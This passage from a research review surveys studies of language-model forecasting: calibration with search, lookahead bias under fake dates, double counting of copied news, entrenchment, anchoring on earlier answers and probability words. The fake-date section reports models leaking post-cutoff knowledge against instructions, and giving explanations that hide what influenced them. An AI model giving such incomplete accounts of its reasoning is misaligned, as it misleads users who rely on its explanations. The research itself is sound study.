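Stated confidence can also rise when models have access to a search tool. *Look It Up* (2025) compared models' confidence with and without web search. Search improved accuracy overall, but confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether an answer was correct. GPT-5's Brier score worsened from 0.15 to 0.29, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.17 to 0.33. Search results usually contain some information, so this is not a clean test of uninformative input. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests an explanation for the higher confidence that could also apply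 to market panels. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a web search returns results whether or not they answer the question, so a model may treat the presence of results as support for its answer.

### Worse than always saying 50%

The forecasts that models made after seeing the full stock panel had a Brier score of 0.281, compared with 0.250 for a constant forecast of 50%. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.008 to 0.056.

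A rough calculation separates two sources of this loss. If every forecast were 7.7 percentage points away from 50%, a forecast on the correct side would score (0.5 - 0.077)^2 = 0.179, and one on the wrong side would score (0.5 + 0.077)^2 = 0.333. Choosing the correct side half the time would give an average of 0.256, only slightly worse than the 0.250 from always answering 50%. But the models chose the correct side only 35.6% of the time, excluding answers of exactly 50%. At that rate the average would be 0.278, close to the observed score. Most of the loss therefore came from choosing the wrong side, and relatively little came from moving away from 50%.

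The models also tended to give a price rise a higher probability when the price did not rise than when it did. Their AUC (also called AUROC) was 0.346, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The price rose 35.3% of the time when they gave a rise a probability of 55% to 65%, and 66.7% of the time when they gave it 35% to 45%.

These results do not show that someone could profit by betting against the models. The 257 forecasts cover at most 40 cases, and different models' forecasts for the same case agreed 90% of the time. The models mostly predicted that recent price trends would continue, so if prices happened to reverse during that period, nearly all the models would have been wrong together.

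The reported 95% interval for the AUROC, 0.280 to 0.413, is about as narrow as it would be if all 257 forecasts were independent. If the models had instead agreed completely, there would be only one independent forecast for each of 40 cases. Guessing would then produce an AUROC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of samples, so a result of 0.346 would not be unusual. Cases from the same weeks would be even less independent. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the panels helped, but only weak evidence that the models' forecasts would do worse than guessing in another period.

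### Asking first whether the question is knowable

When the researcher added a short instruction telling models to classify whether the question was knowable before choosing what to do, the share of answers with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. The models called the question inherently unpredictable 90% of the time, and when they did, they answered in only four of 910 decisions across the bare and full-panel versions.

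A longer prompt might have made the models more careful regardless of its content, so the researcher also tested a placebo, an instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent. With the placebo, the models still answered 47.6% of the time, and some answered more often than without it. The knowability instruction did not measurably worsen the models' performance on questions that the panel could settle, so it did not simply make them decline everything.

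Part of the instruction's effect may come from the order of the response. The original format asked for the decision, then the probability, then one sentence of reasoning, so a model that did no reasoning beforehand had to decide before writing anything about whether the question was predictable. The instruction put that judgment first, and a model that called a question unpredictable and then answered it would have obviously contradicted itself. The result shows that models could tell predictable questions from unpredictable ones when asked, but it doesn't establish that they had done so in the original version and then ignored their own judgment.

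Six open-weight models provide more direct evidence that the information was available. Their reported predictive edge distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.887. A simple cutoff on that figure would have classified 83.7% of the questions correctly, whereas the models' own choices were right 67.9% of the time. (The second figure rises to 73.9% without the tool calls, which the researcher counted as errors.)

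Training can also change whether a model answers. The researcher trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 artificial problems, mostly about things like dice, coins and timers. It then answered none of the 40 unpredictable stock questions at any level of evidence, but still answered questions that the panel could settle. The training was less reliable when the response format left no room for reasoning. In that format, the model's average stated confidence on answerable questions was 84.0%, but only 57.2% of its answers were correct. The training examples contained only two probabilities, 10% and 90%, which probably explains much of the overconfidence.

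### Stated beliefs and actions in other experiments

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found larger conflicts between what models state and what they do. They asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, then had them bet on those events at prices from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model that gives an event 60% should bet on it if the price implies 40%. No model bet consistently with its own probability more than 79% of the time, and several strong models usually bet against theirs.

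Most of the models could do the betting task. In a warm-up with a fair coin, where the market put the chance of heads at 25%, GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bets. They did worse when they had to estimate the probability themselves.

Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable or accidental. A model might treat the market price as evidence and move its estimate towards it, which would justify a smaller bet but not a bet on the opposite side. If its estimate is close to the price, a small random change between the two requests could reverse the bet. Neither explanation seems sufficient for models that often bet against beliefs they had stated with high confidence.

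Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, got a different result. They offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Every model was overconfident, but its decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities it had stated. Models that accepted too many contracts did so mainly because their estimates were too high.

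Differences in design may explain much of the disagreement. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, models were offered contracts with explicit rewards and penalties, so a higher probability of success clearly made accepting more attractive. The choice to answer or decline is vaguer, because even a probability of exactly 50% counts as an answer. The two studies also used different models, and the contracts concerned the models' own success rather than outside events.

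Reasoning before acting might also narrow the gap. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and how much it valued each position from its choices. They calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs. The loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first, even though its estimated beliefs were less precise after reasoning. In a few cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but still walked into it.

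The grid results come from one model and a task with no forecasts, so they support the explanation for the knowability instruction only indirectly. But they make it more plausible that a model can have the information it needs without using it in a quick decision.

### The same statistics with a different date

The label on a display can change how a model interprets the numbers in it. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation for a past quarter and asked them to forecast one of the three a year ahead. They then presented the same figures as if they were from around February 2030. Both prompts told the model to ignore everything it knew about the world after a cutoff date, except the figures provided.

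For statistics from spring 2005, the two tests looked like this:

| Test | Real date | Fake date | Ignore knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | May 15, 2005 | February 15, 2030 | May 15, 2002 |
| II | May 15, 2005 | February 15, 2030 | May 15, 2005 |

In Test I, a model that follows the instruction uses only the statistics in the prompt as information about the three years before the real date, so it should give the same range of forecasts for both dates. A difference suggests lookahead bias, the use of information from after the cutoff. This is a natural risk because, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains, training data contain both the original news and later articles about what happened next.

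In Test II, the model may use any information it has up to the real date, so a difference can come from lookahead bias or from ordinary knowledge of the period, such as recent economic policy. Even ordinary knowledge is a problem when testing a model on past data, because the model has much more information about 2005 than it will have about the months after its training ended. Its past accuracy may therefore overstate its future accuracy.

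Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 quarters from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each version of a prompt. None of the models passed either test for any of the three variables. The largest differences occurred around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic in 2020.

In one pair of responses, DeepSeek-V3.1 forecast growth using figures from spring 2021, when the interest rate was 0%, growth was 0.4% and inflation was 4.2%. With the real date, the model described a recovery from the pandemic and forecast growth of 5.2%. With the fake date, it expected higher interest rates to slow the economy and forecast -0.8%. Under the Test I instruction, the model was supposed to ignore everything after May 2018, including the pandemic.

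The models' explanations did not always reveal what had influenced them. When given the real date, in November 2008, DeepSeek-V3.1 often argued sensibly that the risk of recession outweighed the risk of inflation, without mentioning the crisis. When given the fake date, it gave more weight to inflation. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had little reason to suspect that the date mattered.

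No model passed, but the test is strict. A model fails if its forecasts clearly differ in even one of the 80 quarters, after a correction for the number of comparisons. In Test II, the interest-rate forecasts of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 were indistinguishable between the two dates throughout 2009. But many other quarters showed clear differences, so the failures do not depend on one or two unusual quarters.

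A failure also doesn't prove that a model used information from the future. The model might respond to the date itself, or misinterpret an odd request to forecast 2031 while ignoring everything since 2002. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff near the models' release and compared future dates up to 2035. Most of the differences were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. Exceptions included seasonal patterns in Qwen3's growth forecasts and, for statistics from February 2025, some shifts between future dates that were as large as the main effect. A pass doesn't rule out the use of later information either, because that information could influence both forecasts equally.

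A good forecaster should ordinarily take the date into account, because growth of 0.4% means something different after a pandemic than in a stable economy. The date is uninformative here only because the prompt tells the model not to use the knowledge that gives it meaning. The tests therefore measure whether a model can set that knowledge aside. They use forecasts of quantities such as growth, not probabilities.

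One response did show a clear leak of later information. For a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

Training a model only on text from before a certain date would avoid this problem. *DatedGPT* (2026) did so with 12 small models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and found that access to later data significantly increased the returns from stock predictions. But these models have only 1.3 billion parameters, so they cannot show how well a leading model would forecast without hindsight. The stock-panel experiment avoided the problem by using events that happened after the models were trained, but this left only 40 cases.

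## Repeated news and the model's own earlier answers

Even when a news report is highly relevant to an event, a second copy of it may add no information. Suppose reports on whether an event will happen are right 65% of the time. A report that it will happen multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and raises a 50% forecast to 65%. If another outlet reprints that report word for word, the reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1 for a forecaster who has read the original, so the forecast should stay at 65%. Two more agreeing reports from journalists who gathered their information independently would raise it to 86%.

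A model's own earlier answer also adds no new information about the event, because the model produced it from facts that are still in the prompt.

Many reports fall between a copy and an independent confirmation. Two journalists may have spoken to the same official, and each may have misheard something different. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide when each is right 65% of the time. That amount depends on how strongly the reports' errors are correlated. The last column applies their values to a forecast of 50%.

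| Correlation between the reports' correctness | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (full copies) | 1 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues then gave models sets of reports, explained how the reports had come about, and asked for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both at low reasoning effort, weighted the reports almost exactly as in the table. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning off, gave three full copies about as much weight as 2.9 independent reports should get. GPT-6 Luna, also with reasoning off, stayed too close to the starting probability, and at the middle correlations it gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single report should get. Strong models can therefore do this calculation when the prompt explains how the reports depend on each other, but news feeds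 rarely include that information.

### Copies as confirmations

Copies are common in real news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles had a near-copy at another outlet in the same sample. Most of the copies came from news agencies, syndication or newspapers with the same owner.

They then showed models false claims about 80 invented people, each backed by one or more reports from invented outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. Without a report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table gives the share they accepted with reports. For the last column, the prompt also said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

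| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three wordings | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The models had no way to tell these claims from true ones and accepted both about equally often, so accepting a claim was not in itself a mistake. Their mistake was to accept many more after seeing the same text three times. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. But when the model could also answer "unsure", it called 11% of the claims true after one report and 59% after three copies.

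Ten copies of a report persuaded the two smaller models less than three copies did. The names of the outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims.

These percentages are based on true-or-false answers, not stated probabilities. A small rise in a model's probabilities could change many answers from false to true, so a forecast could drift much less than the table suggests.

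Treating copies as independent also makes a forecaster overconfident. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated a formula that treats copies this way. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports drawn from the same evidence.

### More articles and higher forecasts

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mainly tested whether invented articles could mislead a system that forecasts real events. They also ran a placebo test with balanced articles, which is more relevant here.

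They built three systems from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Each system searched 17.4 million news articles for coverage from the 60 days before the forecast, rated the results for relevance, summarised the best ones and took the median of five forecasts. The 500 questions came from forecasting sites and had known outcomes, 15% of which were yes.

Even genuine news made the forecasts worse. With the standard prompt, Qwen's average forecast rose from 33% without news to 49% with it, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, the same score it would get by always answering 50%. The news slightly improved its ranking of the events (AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72) but pushed its probabilities too high. Lu and Zhang report that the average forecast was 20% when the system found no articles and 46% when it found three to five. Part of that difference could be legitimate,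 because likely events may attract more coverage.

The placebo test avoids this problem by adding articles to the same questions. Lu and Zhang had a model write five articles per question that gave equal weight to developments on both sides. The average forecast rose by 3.6 points for standard Qwen, 7.0 points for Qwen with a prompt that stressed base rates, and 2.9 points for Hermes. All three Brier scores got worse. Repeating a run without the articles changed standard Qwen's individual forecasts by six points on average, but random changes in both directions would nearly cancel out in the average over 500 questions.

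A pull towards 50% doesn't fully explain the rise, since standard Qwen and Hermes already averaged 49% and 48%, and both ended above 50%. But the articles may not have been neutral. In the printed example, the question is whether Tether, a digital-currency company, will become insolvent, and the "balanced" article describes subpoenas and missed reserve requirements. Anyone who believed it would reasonably raise their forecast. The test therefore suggests, but doesn't quite prove, that these small models treat on-topic text as evidence for "yes" whatever it contains. Another result supports this interpretation. When Lu and Zhang made a separate forecast from each genuine article and took the median, standard Qwen's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222.

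Larger models also gained little from news. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) gave four models 150 questions with and without ten news snippets. GPT-5 answered 94 correctly without news and 99 with it. The other three did slightly worse with news, including DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 94 to 88. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance and fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment, though each subject had only 25 questions.

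Accuracy is the safer measure here because some of the numbers used to compute the reported Brier scores were probably confidence in the answer "no" rather than probabilities of "yes". GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had all been probabilities of "yes" that matched its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

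Karkar and Chopra describe how news turned correct answers into wrong ones:

- **Recency.** Asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model answered no, with a figure of 0.34. After snippets about record highs and analysts' higher targets, it answered yes, with 0.54.
- **Rumour.** A model expected that tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. It changed its answer after reading headlines that a rise to 150% was likely, although the question required the tariffs to be in force.
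- **A shift of definition.** Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model first took MATS to be an academic programme. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model then answered a question about that.

The stock-market case comes closest to repetition, since several snippets about one rally largely restate the same fact. But it is weak evidence of an error, because an event with a 54% chance often fails to happen. The MATS case is a clearer error, because the model was no longer forecasting the right event.

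### The martingale property

Real news should move a forecast, and usually nobody knows by exactly how much. A forecaster can still be wrong in a detectable way if the average change is predictable in advance. The martingale property rules this out: the expected later belief must equal the present belief. As a formula,

E[p_later given what the forecaster knows now] = p_now.

Suppose a forecaster gives a product launch a 60% chance of being on time and is waiting for an inspection report. There is a 60% chance the report will be good and raise the forecast to 80%, and a 40% chance it will be bad and lower the forecast to 30%. The expected later forecast should equal the current one, and it does: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger. If the expected later forecast were 65%, the forecaster should already be saying 65%.

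The martingale property is most useful for material that might be informative, such as a search result or a model's own reasoning.

### Answering the same question again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the property on a model's own answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer one multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all its earlier answers in its context. Before each new answer, they calculated the token probability of every option.

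A model's own answers contain no new information about the world. If the model satisfied the martingale property, the average probability of each option across many sequences of its answers would be the same for the tenth answer as for the first. In the illustrated case, a question from the CommonsenseQA test of everyday reasoning, the averages instead shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

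The researchers largely prevented this drift by seeding the sequence. They asked the question five times in separate calls, so that no answer could influence another, and put those five answers in the prompt before the repeated answering began. They suggest that earlier answers act as a summary of the model's own uncertainty, because the answers vary more when the model doesn't strongly favour one option. Seeding supplies this summary from the start. It also reduced drift on average across 50 questions from three tests, for both Llama and OLMo-3-7B.

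The method makes a model's answers more consistent with each other, but whether that improves calibration depends on the questions. On CommonsenseQA, probabilities estimated from long unseeded sequences gave 50% accuracy, compared with 78% when the researchers asked the question once in the ordinary way. Five seeds brought accuracy back to 78%, but the expected calibration error was 0.197, worse than with unseeded sequences (0.127) or the ordinary question (0.107). On the other two tests, five seeds gave better calibration than no seeds.

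### Measuring entrenchment

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the property to test whether models reason themselves deeper into their first opinion. They compared each belief with the next one as the reasoning progressed and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = slope × starting belief + constant.

The slope is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on four questions and ends with 17%, 39%, 61% and 83%. The changes are -3, -1, +1 and +3 points, so the change rises by one point for every ten points of starting belief, which is a slope of 0.1. He and colleagues call a positive slope entrenchment, because beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

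The score would not detect a uniform shift. If all four beliefs had risen by five points, the slope would be zero and the constant would be five, even though the change was perfectly predictable. A test for the upward drift in Lu and Zhang's placebo run would have to include the constant as well.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasts, opinion questions and decisions about academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. The average slope for forecasts was 0.037 per reasoning step, so a belief that started at 90% would be expected to rise about 1.5 points more per step than one that started at 50%. The average was more than twice as large for opinion questions and for decisions about papers. Combinations with slopes further from zero also tended to have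 worse Brier scores in forecasting.

The beliefs in this study are not numbers that the models stated. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed, which introduces measurement error. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that such errors bias the slope. If the judge reads a starting belief of 60% as 65% and the later belief correctly, the model appears to have started high and then fallen. For a perfectly rational reasoner, the measured slope is then

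-(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the errors).

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, this bias is -25/650, or about -0.038. That is as large as He and colleagues' average result for forecasts, but in the opposite direction. Random errors of this kind would have made entrenchment look smaller than it was, so they can't explain the positive scores.

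Akke and colleagues remove the bias by using the belief from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the two beliefs being compared:

corrected slope = Cov(change, previous belief) / Cov(starting belief, previous belief).

In a simulation of a rational reasoner, the uncorrected slope was -0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, close to the true value of zero. But even the corrected slope can be negative for a model that handles evidence correctly. The property concerns what the forecaster should expect, so if a model's starting beliefs are too extreme, good evidence will tend to make them less extreme.

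### Seeing the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google Research and University College London isolated the effect of a model's earlier answer by hiding that answer in some trials. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also included advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was also replaced with "xx".

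The main results are for Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 questions. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its earlier answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. With no advice, the model never changed an answer that it was shown.

The researchers tracked the token probability of the model's first choice, even if the model later switched. This keeps the event fixed, so the irrelevance condition applies. With no advice and the first answer hidden, average confidence was off by only 0.001. With the answer visible, it was 21 percentage points too high.

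Simple copying does not explain this. In an easier task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it had been replaced, compared with 8.8% when it was the model's own.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer appears to be its own or the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, across six open-weight models, confidence was up to 26% higher for the model's own answer than for the identical answer presented as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence.

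These effects may be different for probabilities that a model writes out. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that written confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities are more closely related to the evidence. If so, an earlier answer in the conversation could affect a written forecast even more, but this has not been tested.

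The same Gemma model reacted too strongly to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice had close to the correct effect. For example, if a model is 70% confident and receives opposing advice from a source that is 70% accurate, its confidence should fall to 50%, but a fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 18%.

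### Too little movement on real news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) found in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* that models often underreact to news, even though uninformative inputs easily shift their answers. Their test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 question-news pairs based on 203 questions from Metaculus. They took a new comment on the site as a sign that something had happened, searched for news from the preceding week and kept the article most similar to the comment. They then compared the change in a model's forecast with the change in the human community's forecast.

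The models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, often changed their probabilities too little or in the wrong direction. The best one matched the human direction (up, down or no real change) only 35% of the time. When asked directly for the direction instead of two probabilities, an 8-billion-parameter model reached almost 49%, so its stated probabilities left out some of what it could extract from the news.

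Including all the earlier articles in the prompt along with the latest one didn't help the larger models. The best model's agreement fell from 35% to 32%, and the two larger models changed their forecasts more often when the human forecast had not changed.

The evidence for under-reaction is weaker than the evidence for poor agreement. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so rounding could hide a small but correct change. Yuan and colleagues also rescaled the human forecasts so that 100% became 73%, which makes the sizes of the changes hard to compare. People on Metaculus may also have responded to information that was not in the article.

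Responding too little to the strength of evidence and too much to the amount of text can make a model both under-react to evidence and over-react to empty input. Suppose a model doubles the odds of an event whenever it reads an article that seems to support it, regardless of how much evidence the article adds. It starts at 10% and reads a report that should multiply the odds by four, raising the probability to 31%. The model under-reacts and moves only to 18%. It then reads a copy of the report, which should change nothing, and moves to 31%, which is correct only by luck. After three more copies it reaches 78%.

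Akke and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier card-drawing experiments. People overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and language models also overreacted to weak signals. The type of input matters too. A study by He and colleagues found entrenchment when models reasoned without new evidence. Akke and colleagues, after correcting for measurement error, found that five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, overreacted to new results when choosing laboratory experiments.

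An instruction to react less would therefore correct one error and worsen the other. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were full copies, this reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's average squared error, measured against the correct probability, by 0.030. When the reports from each source erred independently, it increased the error by about the same amount. Claude Opus 5.5 had been almost exactly right on the independent reports, and the instruction raised its error by 0.044 because it made the model discard good evidence.

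## Probability words and probability numbers

News reports rarely give a probability as a number. They call a merger "likely" or a default "improbable", so a model that forecasts from them has to turn the word into a number. If the model answers in words, it has to turn its number back into a word, which the reader must then interpret. The probability can change at each step without any new information about the event.

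### What people mean by "likely"

In 1964 Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed guidelines for matching probability words to numbers, so that readers of intelligence reports would know what the analysts meant. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) lists the results of a much later survey of 123 people. Their median interpretation was 95% for "almost certain", 70% for "likely", 20% for "unlikely" and 5% for "highly unlikely".

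Individual readings varied a lot, with a spread around the median of about 11 percentage points for "likely", 15 for "unlikely" and 17 for "highly unlikely". Someone who hears that a loss is "highly unlikely" may therefore take that to mean 1% or 20%.

Official definitions don't necessarily help, because many readers don't know them. European guidance on medicines defines "common" side effects as those that occur in 1% to 10% of cases. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) compares this range with a review of earlier studies, in which people took "common" to mean 59% on average.

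### How models read the words

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4, with the same 123 people on 17 expressions. They put each expression into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked each model for the probability of the event.

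In English, GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for 12 of the 17 expressions, and GPT-3.5's for 11. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely", but matched it for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, though the Chinese phrase may not be an exact equivalent.

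The people's and models' answers aren't fully comparable. The people rated the expressions themselves, whereas the models had to predict what would happen, so the models' answers may depend on assumptions about launches as well as on the interpretation of "probably".

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) avoided this problem in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* by leaving out the sentence. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions stood for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher probabilities than people did for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among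 people. People also disagree with each other about this word, since some take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

Comparing pairs of opposites gives the size of the upward shift. People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and the models' add up to almost 96%, so the models' readings of these two words are about five points higher on average. The shift is just under four points for "probable" and "improbable", and between one and two points for "very likely" and "very unlikely". If "unlikely" is the exact opposite of "likely", the two readings should add up to 100%. By that standard, the models' scale is more coherent than the human one, even though it matches human usage less well.

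Petridis and colleagues also looked for a larger shift in negative words such as "unlikely". The extra shift averaged 2.1 points, but the median model's was only 0.9 points, and the effect was not significant when the models had to explain their answers. They call the effect suggestive rather than established.

Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers steadier, but it occasionally led to strange mistakes. In one response about "almost certain", gpt-oss-20b estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text and answered 1%.

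### Consistent, but on a different scale

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model's two translations agreed. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate call, they asked what number the phrase stood for. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers.

The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano and 27.0 for Mistral-7B, both worse than the 25 points expected from a model that always answers 50.

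Some error is unavoidable because a model uses only a limited number of phrases. If its answers take k evenly spaced values, a number chosen at random will be 25/k points from the nearest one on average. GPT-5.4's error was 5.0 points, and it could hardly have been below 2.8 because the model returned only nine different numbers.

A small round-trip error shows that a model converts its own words back to roughly the numbers it started with, but not that people would interpret those words the same way. If a model always writes "unlikely" for 30% and always converts "unlikely" back to 30%, its error at that point is zero, yet a typical person would understand 20%. Petridis and colleagues found that self-consistency and agreement with people were only loosely related. They warn that because models attach higher numbers to most of these words than people do, a person reading a model's "unlikely"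 will tend to underestimate the risk the model assigned.

The evidence for this warning comes from probability words presented without context, using a single wording of the instructions. The human averages come from a review published in 1990, and usage may have changed since.

### How models choose the words

In use, models often have to describe figures that someone else has calculated. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one with a phrase such as "is likely to be". In their example, 12 of the 20 heights are below 99, so a fairly mild phrase would suit the claim that the next height will be below 99. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four of their measures of consistency. But its near-perfect score on one was misleading, because it had often chosen the same phrase for a whole series of questions even though the probability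 rose from one to the next.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) reports a larger test with nine models. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of an event, as if from a separate forecasting program. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the prediction's uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers drew the estimates from Beta distributions, so they knew both the most likely value and how tightly the estimates clustered around it.

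They measured how often a model chose the same phrase when given the same prompt again, and whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers. They call the second measure calibration, although it concerns the order of the phrases, not how often events happen. The table shows some of the results. The best possible score is 1.

| Model | Same likelihood phrase on repeat | Order of likelihood phrases | Order of uncertainty phrases |
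|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

DeepSeek-R1 7B nearly always repeated its choice of likelihood phrase, but its phrases carried little information about the numbers. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.4 used one fixed likelihood phrase for each of the ten probability levels in the test.

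The estimates came with one of six stories, about floods, cancer, a severe drug reaction, gambling, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights. The story shouldn't affect how a model describes a given set of numbers, but it changed both scores for most models, though GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected. No story made every model better or worse, and higher stakes had no systematic effect.

Raising the sampling temperature made most models less likely to repeat a phrase and slightly improved the order scores. The improvement may not mean much, because the score drops when a model leaves some phrases unused, and more random sampling leads models to use more of them.

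Cerda-Mardini and colleagues first suspected that the models had trouble summarising 100 numbers, so they repeated the test with the most likely value and a measure of certainty stated in the prompt. The choice of story then mattered less, but no model's scores improved. They conclude that the models go wrong when turning numbers into words. This is convincing for likelihood, because a model that has been told the most likely value is 15% has little left to do except pick a phrase.

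The argument is weaker for uncertainty. The measure of certainty was a hypothetical sample size between 50 and 950, and the prompt gave no guidance on what size should count as "somewhat certain". The estimates also never varied much. When they centred on 50%, their standard deviation was about 7 percentage points at the smallest sample size and 1.6 at the largest. A sensible writer might call both predictions "highly certain".

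The models described uncertainty poorly, mostly using "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", but probably not as poorly as the original scores suggest. A model that used only three of the seven phrases, in perfect order, could score at most log 3 / log 7 = 0.56. When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance of the distribution, GPT-5.4's result for uncertainty rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

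The researchers also compared the likelihood phrases with numerical ranges set by experts. GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 points on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. Every model chose phrases that were too strong on average, though GPT-5.4's were too strong by only one point. A reader who used the expert ranges would therefore overestimate the probability, whereas Petridis and colleagues warn about the opposite error. The two studies used different human scales, and most of the models in this one were small. Anyone who wants to correct for the bias would first need to check whether their own model's phrases are too strong or too weak.

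### What a model's words are worth

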